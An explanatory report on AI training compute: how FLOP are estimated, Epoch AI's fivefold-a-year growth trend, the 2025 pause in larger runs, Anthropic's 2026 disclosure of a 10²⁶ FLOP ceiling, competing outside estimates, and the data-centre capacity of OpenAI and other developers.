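# Training runs 10 to 100 times larger than today's: compute trends, infrastructure and governance

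## What is training compute, and how is it counted?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude consist of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, gradually adjusting these numbers until the model performs well. More arithmetic has tended to produce better models, so developers have kept using more of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest AI companies are now building data centres that could carry training runs 10 to 100 times larger than those behind their current models. The European Union's AI Act already uses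 training compute to help decide which models need extra rules.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which means a single addition or multiplication. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition in one step, and most people who count compute treat that step as two FLOP because chipmakers do the same when they state a chip's speed. FLOP measures the total number of operations in a training run, while FLOP per second measures speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is ten times larger than a run of 10²⁶.

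### Counting from the model

A developer who knows the model's design can work out the number of operations directly. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies something by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, so this "forward pass" costs about two FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a "backward pass", in which the computer works out how each parameter should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much, for a reason that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out. At every layer of the network, the computer has to calculate how the error depends on that layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can hand the error back to the layer before. Each of these calculations is about as much work as the forward pass. Two FLOP forward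 and four back make six, which gives the formula:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, applies this to several small models without naming them. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The second model has about a sixth of the parameters but used nearly twice the compute, so parameter count is a poor guide to training compute.

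The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which have many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. The formula should include only the parameters used for each token. For example, NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips, uses a hypothetical training run as a benchmark for its newest systems: a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. Counting all 10 trillion parameters gives 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If only one in twenty were active, the correct figure would be 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

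The formula is approximate even for simpler designs because it omits some minor operations and the extra computation needed for very long passages of text. These omissions usually make little difference for large models.

### Counting from the hardware

People outside a company seldom know its model's parameters or its training data. They may know something about its chips, and then they can use another formula:

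**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips across the network. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its model database, gives a typical figure of 30 to 50% for large runs.

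NVIDIA's H100 chip has become the field's standard measure of computing power. Its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion FLOP per second, or about 10¹⁵. At 40% utilisation, it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), one H100 delivers about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so completing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes about 32,500 of them. With half the chips, the same run would take 180 days.

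Outsiders mostly have to guess utilisation, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model when it has enough information to use either method. It also gives its figures error ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. These ranges extend in either direction by a factor of 3 for its best class of estimates, 10 for the middle class, and 31 for the class it labels "speculative". Its example of a speculative estimate is the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, for which it had only second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of training. Developers can make much more accurate estimates from their own records, and the European Commission expects companies to estimate their training compute to within 30%.

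For some models, even the chips are unknown. Epoch then estimates training compute from the model's scores on standard tests, using the compute that other models of similar efficiency needed to reach those scores. This is reasonable as a last resort, but such an estimate cannot be used as evidence that more compute leads to higher scores, because it is based on that assumption. Epoch advises leaving these figures out of any analysis of that question.

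### Number formats

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Using 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 makes each number less exact but the arithmetic faster. An H100 runs 8-bit arithmetic at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, twice its 16-bit speed. The gap can be wider on newer chips. NVIDIA rates its Rubin chip at 4,000 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, 17,500 trillion in 8-bit and 35,000 trillion in 4-bit training, so moving from 16 to 8 bits makes it about 4.4 times as fast.

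The usual convention is to count every operation as one, whatever its precision. The Commission and Epoch both do this, as does the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a set of recommendations from an industry body of leading AI developers. The Forum argues that the number of operations is the main driver of what a model can do.

The rule is workable, but it makes outside estimates depend on the number format used in training. Suppose an analyst learns that a company used 32,500 H100s for 90 days, and guesses 40% utilisation. The run was 10²⁶ FLOP if the company trained in 16-bit arithmetic, but 2 × 10²⁶ if it trained in 8-bit at the same utilisation. With Rubin chips, the 8-bit figure would be more than four times the 16-bit one. A doubling in counted compute can therefore come from a change of format on existing chips, without any new purchases.

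Some speeds on chip product sheets assume "sparsity", which means the chip skips numbers that engineers have set to zero. NVIDIA says this doubles the standard rate on the H100. Rubin's figure of 50,000 trillion FLOP per second for 4-bit inference assumes sparsity, while its training figures are "dense", meaning they do not. Dense figures are the right ones to use for a training run.

### What counts as training

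Training compute is the total computation used to train one finished model, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and any smaller rounds of fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, much of it written by people. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the training process rewards it for success. Training compute excludes the experiments that came before, as well as inference, which is running the finished model for customers or inside the company.

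The definition leaves out most of the computing used for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on this computing with what the final runs of their released models would have cost. The final runs came to about 10% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, generating data and models that were never released, among other things. Final runs probably took a somewhat larger share of the operations than of the money, since companies keep their chips busier during a final run than during research. The figures for the two Chinese companies start from their stock-market filings, while the one for OpenAI is an outside estimate.

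Some work is harder to classify as training compute, such as generating synthetic data, which is text that one AI model writes for another (or itself) to learn from. Under the European Commission's guidelines for the most powerful models, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. Generation can account for most of the total. Generating a token needs only forward passes, which take two FLOP per parameter, while training on it takes six. If the model learns from its own samples and they are all the same length, generating 100 takes 200 units of compute and training on 10 takes 60. Applying the "6 ×" formula to the training tokens alone would miss more than three quarters of the compute.

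The same guidelines let developers leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of "reward models", which grade another model's answers. Developers can also leave out the training of a parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one. A distilled model can owe much of its ability to a parent that took far more compute to train, but its official figure doesn't include that compute.

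Reinforcement learning also makes the hardware method less reliable. Much of the work in this stage is generating the model's attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of roughly 15 to 35% for pretraining, on a version of the H100 with slower connections, and at most about 20% for reinforcement learning. At 10% utilisation, the 32,500 H100s from the example above would need a year to do what they did in 90 days at 40%. As reinforcement learning takes up more of a run, an analyst who still assumes 40% throughout will overestimate the compute used.

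### Capacity: H100-equivalents and gigawatts

News about AI infrastructure rarely gives figures in FLOP. Companies announce the number of chips or, more often, the electrical power, and both indicate how much computing a site or company could do at any one moment.

To add up different kinds of chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. A GB200, from the NVIDIA generation after the H100, counts as 2.53. By NVIDIA's figures, the newer Rubin chip equals 8.8 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic but only 4 in 16-bit. Multiplying a Rubin site's capacity in H100-equivalents by the 3 × 10²¹ FLOP from the 16-bit example would therefore overstate the compute of a 16-bit run by a factor of more than two.

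Power is an even rougher measure, because how much computing a gigawatt (one billion watts) supports depends on the chips. Epoch estimates that an installed H100 draws 1,453 watts, including its share of the servers and networking, and a GB200 about 2,090. A gigawatt would run about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 1.2 million H100s. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt site, which scales to about 3.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. This is a manufacturer's design figure that nobody has measured at a working site.

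Estimates of computing capacity based on a company's power use also depend on which power it reports. "IT power" covers only the computing equipment, while facility power includes cooling and other overheads and can be 10 to 70% higher. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 but didn't make clear which it meant. Epoch AI thought IT power was much more likely and estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million, which lends some support to Epoch AI's figure.

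Computing capacity grows faster than power because chips improve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that in the two years from the end of 2023, OpenAI's power grew between nine- and tenfold from 0.2 gigawatts, while its capacity in H100-equivalents grew about 17-fold.

Capacity is a speed, so it doesn't determine the size of a training run, which also depends on how many chips the company assigns to the run and for how long. Epoch AI notes that a company with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at the same time. It also reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for inference and half for research and development. If final training runs still took around a tenth of the research and development share, as they did in 2024, they used about a twentieth of OpenAI's total computing.

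### Ten times what?

A claim that a future run will be "10 times larger" needs to name the model it is being compared with. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training took 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 (2020), 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be 10 times larger than Gemini Ultra's, 25 times larger than GPT-4's and about 1,700 times larger than GPT-3's. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra came out within nine months of each other, yet the choice of which to treat as "current" changes the multiple by a factor of 2.5.

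GPT-4's compute figure is also speculative, so "10 times GPT-4" could be off by more than a factor of ten. Both sides of the comparison have to measure the same thing. Comparing an old model's pretraining with a new model's pretraining and reinforcement learning exaggerates the growth, as does switching from 16-bit to 8-bit speeds partway through the calculation.

Even a well-measured baseline goes out of date quickly. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a run 10 times larger than last year's largest is only twice the size of this year's largest.

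## How much compute did the largest runs use, and how fast has that grown?

The fivefold growth rate comes from a 2024 Epoch AI analysis of data up to May of that year. The researchers used their database of notable AI models, which covers models with any of the following: a highly cited paper, a record benchmark score, historical importance or many users. They selected the language models that were among the ten largest by training compute when released, and fitted exponential curves to compute over time. On a chart whose vertical axis counts powers of ten, exponential growth is a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate.

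A single straight line fitted the training compute of language models poorly, and a line with a bend around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3, fitted better. After the bend, the training compute of the largest language models grew 5.0-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch AI's explanation is that language models began small, grew very fast until they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds, and then slowed to the pace of the field.

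Forecasts vary considerably across that interval. At 5.0-fold a year, compute grows 10 times in 17 months and 100 times in just under three years. The same increases take two and four years at 3.1-fold, and 14 and 28 months at 7.3-fold.

The result also depends on which curve is fitted and which models are included. A curve that allows a sudden jump in 2020 instead of a bend fits about equally well and gives growth of 6.7-fold a year. For the largest AI models of all kinds, growth since 2018 is 4.2-fold a year without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and 3.3-fold with them. These two Go-playing programs spent most of their training compute on simulated games. Training compute for the top models grew about fivefold a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about sevenfold at Meta, over somewhat different periods.

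The researchers checked how well steady growth from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, would have predicted the compute used by later models. For GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, fourfold annual growth gives 10²⁵ FLOP and fivefold growth gives 3 × 10²⁵, while their estimate is 2 × 10²⁵. For Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the predictions are 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate is 5 × 10²⁵. The check is not fully independent, because both models are also in the data that produced the growth rates. Using only models from before GPT-3, the researchers got growth rates of roughly 3 to 7 times per year, which would have given a much wider range of predictions.

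When Epoch AI updated its dashboard in November 2026, it still put growth at fivefold a year. It estimates that the compute used to train the top five language models has doubled every 5.2 months and risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

Epoch AI attributes this growth to companies using more chips at once, chips becoming more powerful and better value, and training runs becoming longer. It also estimates that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold while cost grows 3.5-fold, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before. That is close to the 1.49-fold annual improvement in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI has found since 2023. Most of the growth therefore came from paying for more chips and more chip time, and a smaller part from better value. Growth from longer runs is limited, because a company that trains one model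 for too long finishes with outdated chips and methods.

### Estimating a run from outside

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, so the figure in the trend line comes from reports about its hardware. Transformer's late-2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that leaked data examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggests OpenAI used about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 25,000 of them would do 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days, so Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ corresponds to utilisation of 31%, which is at the low end of the normal range. At 45% utilisation, the run would have used 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the leak is wrong about the number of chips, the estimate is wrong in the same proportion.

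An analyst who knows only what a run cost can estimate its compute by dividing the cost by the hourly price of a chip and converting the chip-hours to FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it cost around $500 million to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. At $2 an hour for an H100, that would buy 250 million chip-hours, or 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The estimate falls to 2.4 × 10²⁶ if the price is $3 an hour, and rises to 7.1 × 10²⁶ if the price is $2 but the run used 8-bit arithmetic. Uncertainty about the price and number format therefore produces a threefold range, even if the $500 million is correct. Epoch AI's model database gives a figure for Grok 4 of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which lies inside that range. This agreement is weak evidence if the cost was itself calculated from an estimate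 of the compute, as such costs sometimes are.

The last resort, inferring compute from benchmark scores, works only when companies train their models in similar ways. It would have been badly wrong in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute.

Compute grew by a factor of thousands over the six years, and the errors in different estimates partly cancel out, so the trend can be reliable even if individual estimates are off by a factor of 3 or more. Errors that large often make a comparison between two models from the same year unreliable.

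The newest models often have no compute estimate. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected public data on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, taking compute figures mainly from Epoch AI and Our World in Data. All 35 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a compute figure. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had none, including all those from 2026.

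Costa picked the systems for a study of how compute relates to ability, and stresses that they are a sample rather than a census, so 19 in 27 is not the rate for the whole industry. More importantly, the gaps in the data aren't random, because whether a model has a compute figure depends on who made it, whether it is open and when it came out. The closed models of 2026 include the most capable ones in the world. To extend a trend line to the present, an analyst has to rely on open models and older closed ones for much of the data, and guess for the companies most likely to have done the largest runs.

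### The interruption of 2025

The fivefold annual growth is for the runs that used the most compute, which don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI pointed out in September 2025 that most of the leading models of the previous two and a half years, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that is less than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by 56 over the same period.

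Until then, OpenAI's models had followed a steeper pattern. Each whole-numbered generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. In February 2025 the company released GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Many people found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 came out in August and was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, though Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute.

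The organisation's explanation starts with post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, which by then was largely reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then developed reinforcement learning methods that produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it required far less additional compute because post-training had started so small.

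In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a company spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training with the old methods. With the new methods, it could get equal performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold reduction in pretraining is a rough figure based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

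This explains why OpenAI could do better with less compute, but in principle it could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even stronger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training takes a lot of experimentation, which costs more on a larger model, and people have to design or collect suitable tasks and data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and the public had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. On this account, OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

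OpenAI was also short of chips. You estimated that it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 and probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit about half its chips to one run for three months while customers were using many of the others, which you said "would be pretty irresponsible". Repeating GPT-4's run at 100 times the size would take about 800,000 H100s for months, since each is about three times as fast as the A100s used for GPT-4.

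Many commentators instead concluded from GPT-4.5 that larger pretraining runs had stopped bringing worthwhile gains. They could also point to Grok 4, which had more pretraining than any model before it, yet evaluators didn't find it clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought this was because xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result" while other companies had better algorithms.

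Later figures favour Epoch AI's explanation over the idea that pretraining had stopped working. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict unseen text, and GPT-4.5 did clearly better than o3. But o3 scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The extra pretraining had made GPT-4.5 better at predicting text, while reinforcement learning had done more to improve o3, even though o3 had less pretraining.

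OpenAI's final training run became smaller, but its other uses of compute grew. Epoch AI estimated, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### GPT-6 and its successors

Epoch AI expected the interruption to be short. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows at that rate, it matches pretraining in eight months. After that, tripling post-training again takes about as much compute as tripling pretraining, so post-training no longer offers gains for little extra compute. Epoch AI thought growth that fast could last little more than a year. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute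 than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5 too.

It gave some reasons for doubt, including that good pretraining data or reinforcement learning tasks might run short. The compute count might also become less meaningful. For example, if a large model writes the training data for a small one, people may disagree about whether to include the large model's compute. You expected a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP no earlier than 2027.

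OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and by November 2026 it had a stronger model in internal use. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI published losses of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for the unreleased model, measured on OpenAI's own code (lower is better). Outsiders can't infer training compute from these losses alone, because a better training method can lower the loss just as a larger run can. Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 is plausible, given how many chips OpenAI has added, but unconfirmed.

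### Anthropic's disclosure

The most direct evidence about the runs of 2026 comes from Anthropic. On 4 December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to OpenAI. There he also stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and that many used considerably less.

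Reports differ on who made the statement. 机器之心 credits a post on X by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, while Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) credits Kaplan's article. Both men co-founded Anthropic and are in a position to know. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that a later clarification on X confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If the limit had covered only pretraining, readers could have inferred little from it about models with heavy post-training.

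As the forum analyst Vladimir Nesov quotes it in his reply to backslashN, the claim covers most of the company's 2026 models, among them "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". It gives only an upper limit and names no models. Anthropic sells several sizes, which in its latest family are, from smallest to largest, Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, so the small models alone could account for much of "most". But the quoted phrase implies that at least two of the models under the limit advanced the state of the art when they were released.

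Nesov thinks these were probably Opus models from early in the year. On his reading, the statement is consistent with higher figures for Fable and its close relative Mythos, and probably for Opus 5.5 as well. Opus 5.5 is a hard case because it did push the frontier forward, scoring 177.4 on Anthropic's index in September, compared with 174.6 for Fable 5.1 in August. It might be one of the models Anthropic had in mind, in which case even a very recent leading model used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

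It is also unclear what Anthropic counted. Nesov suspects that the company keeps pretraining the same base model between releases, so Fable 5.2 may be Fable 5.0 with more training. If so, a full count for Fable 5.2 would include the compute used for Fable 5.0. He also suggests that one Opus model may have been partly distilled from Mythos. Under the usual rules for distillation, that model's official total would leave out the compute used to train Mythos.

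Kaplan attributes the low figures to very rapid improvements in training methods. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even with no limits on its research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use so much of it. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it was proposing alternatives to limits based on a single number. That is some reason to treat the forecast with care, but a much weaker reason to doubt a factual statement about the company's own models, which independent evaluators it has agreed to host might be able to check.

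### Outside estimates for 2026

Before this disclosure, Nesov had estimated that the largest models of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, more than ten times the disclosed figure. A comment under another LessWrong post, *my picture of the present in ai*, gives the calculation. In late 2025 each leading AI company had about one to two gigawatts of computing capacity. If 300 megawatts of this went to a single training run, it could power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Either set of chips would provide about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which over three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The comment applies the estimate to Mythos and to an OpenAI model code-named Spud.

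Such a run would use about 65 times as much compute as GPT-4's. It would use eight times as many chips, each about three times as fast, and 8-bit arithmetic would double that speed. The rest would come from slightly better utilisation, as the run would last about as long as GPT-4's.

The calculation is sound, but every input describes what a company could have done. The comment gives no evidence that Anthropic set aside 300 megawatts for Mythos, kept that capacity in use for three months or trained in 8-bit arithmetic. Companies may prefer to use the same capacity to run experiments or serve customers, as OpenAI apparently did in 2025.

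Nesov's estimate for an earlier model makes it easier to see where such figures can go wrong. For the Opus 4 series he had worked backwards from the price that Anthropic charges and the profit it probably makes. Together these suggest what the model costs to run, and so how many active parameters it has. He arrived at 650 billion, and assumed 120 training tokens for each parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in all. The usual formula then gives:

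6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

After Anthropic's statement he revised his assumptions. He now supposes that Anthropic's chips run less efficiently when serving customers, which means the same price implies a smaller model of about 450 billion active parameters. He also halved the ratio to 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion in all:

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

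Nesov's new total is a quarter of the old one and falls below Anthropic's ceiling. The new estimate assumes about 25,000 H100s instead of about 50,000, and 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, and each change halves the total. Both sets of assumptions were reasonable given what outsiders knew, so the fourfold gap is a fair indication of how far off a careful estimate can be when the developer has disclosed nothing.

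Nesov has applied the same reduction to the larger models. He now supposes that Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. He guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has postponed until January 2027. He had previously expected a leading model of 2027 to use about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic.

### Can all these figures be true?

Strictly speaking, these claims are compatible. The estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is for Grok 4, which comes from a different company and a different year. Anthropic said that "most" Claude models are under 10²⁶ FLOP, so Mythos could be an exception at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

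It is unlikely, though, because the highest figure was an inference from what Anthropic could afford, and the analyst behind it has since moved to a much lower one. The different number formats don't reconcile the figures either. The convention counts each operation once whatever its precision, so 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 8-bit and 3 × 10²⁶ in 16-bit cannot both be right for the same model.

The best current guess for Anthropic's largest released models therefore seems to be about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. Little is known about the largest runs at OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2026, and any of them may have used more compute.

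Whether the historical trend has continued also depends on which figure is right. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest estimated run grew about 1,700-fold, or 4.3-fold a year, which is a little below Epoch AI's central rate but well inside its interval. If a company completed a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the spring of 2026, growth since GPT-3 averaged about fourfold a year. If the largest run of 2026 was only 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it was smaller than Grok 4's, and the record has stood for more than a year. The smaller figure would fit You's expectation that nobody would do a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

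AI models improved quickly during 2026, but bigger training runs don't seem to explain the improvement at Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in October that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to a summary by Globaia, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping Anthropic's researchers. Training compute may still have grown at its usual rate.

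### Three baselines

There are thus three defensible figures for the compute used to train "current models". The lowest is 10²⁶ FLOP, which Anthropic itself gives as the ceiling for most of its 2026 models. It suits comparisons with typical leading models. The middle figure is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which suits comparisons with the largest run that has a published estimate from an established database. The highest is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, inferred earlier for the largest models of 2026. It has the weakest support but is useful as an upper figure, because nobody outside the companies can rule out a run of that size.

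The highest baseline is 13 times the lowest, so a run "10 times larger than today's" on the lowest baseline would be smaller than a run some analysts thought had already happened. The last column of the table gives the size of a future 10²⁸ FLOP run as a multiple of each baseline. Since 10²⁶ FLOP is a ceiling, the multiples in the first row would be higher for any model that used less.

| Baseline | Evidence | 10 times | 100 times | A run of 10²⁸ FLOP |
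|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP: most Claude models of 2026 | Company statement (a ceiling) | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ | 100 times |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok 4 (2025) | Outside estimate | 5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 times |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP: largest models of 2026 | Outside inference, since lowered | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | about 8 times |

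## What are the companies building?

The five AI developers with the most computing capacity are probably OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX). In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much capacity each had at the end of 2025. The estimates cover research, training and inference together and count the chips a company uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. For Google and Meta, the figures cover only their frontier AI divisions, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs.

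| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the two companies divide their chips between frontier AI and other work, such as choosing which posts and adverts people see. OpenAI may have been slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but the data aren't good enough to be sure.

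The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's working AI chips then totaled about 16 million, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use, or 12 million assuming six months. The five developers therefore had between 38% and about half of the total. They can grow by renting more of the rest as well as by building.

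No comparable company totals exist for 2026, so the best evidence comes from individual sites, which Epoch AI tracks through satellite images, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the tracker covered 44% of global AI compute in September, so it may miss a good deal of each company's capacity.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its power capacity over time. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. In April 2026 it told investors that it expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts in 2027 and 30 GW by 2030 (Quartz, 2026). *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (Kim) adds that the company had identified just over 8 GW so far, and that a source saw a route to another 14 GW.

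If "low double-digit" means 12 GW at the end of 2027, OpenAI's power would grow 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than the threefold growth of 2024 and 2025. Some outside analysts forecast in the spring that it would have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, which would keep it on track for 12 GW. But the company may lower its target. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that executives discussed in November whether to revise the 2027 figure, after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won elections in several states. They had not announced a decision.

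OpenAI's largest known site, in Abilene, Texas, is the first in the Stargate programme, which OpenAI runs with the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI is the only user. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site at 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts of IT power, in eight buildings. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of them. Epoch AI infers from the pace of earlier buildings that the last two started up around 1 November, so a quarter of the total is unconfirmed. Abilene had 255,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so on these figures it has added about 760,000 to OpenAI's capacity this year. OpenAI also uses Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, which has about 769,000 H100-equivalents, but shares it with Microsoft.

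Six more US Stargate sites were under construction in April, and none was running, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). With Abilene, they would have more than 9 GW of facility power. The largest are in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and Shackelford County, Texas, at 2.2 and 2.0 GW. Epoch AI gave no completion date for a small site in Lordstown, Ohio, but expected the other five to be complete in the last quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the Doña Ana County site will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents by then, five times Abilene's capacity, mostly because its chips will be newer. Abroad, the Emirati company G42 is building a site for OpenAI that could have 2 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

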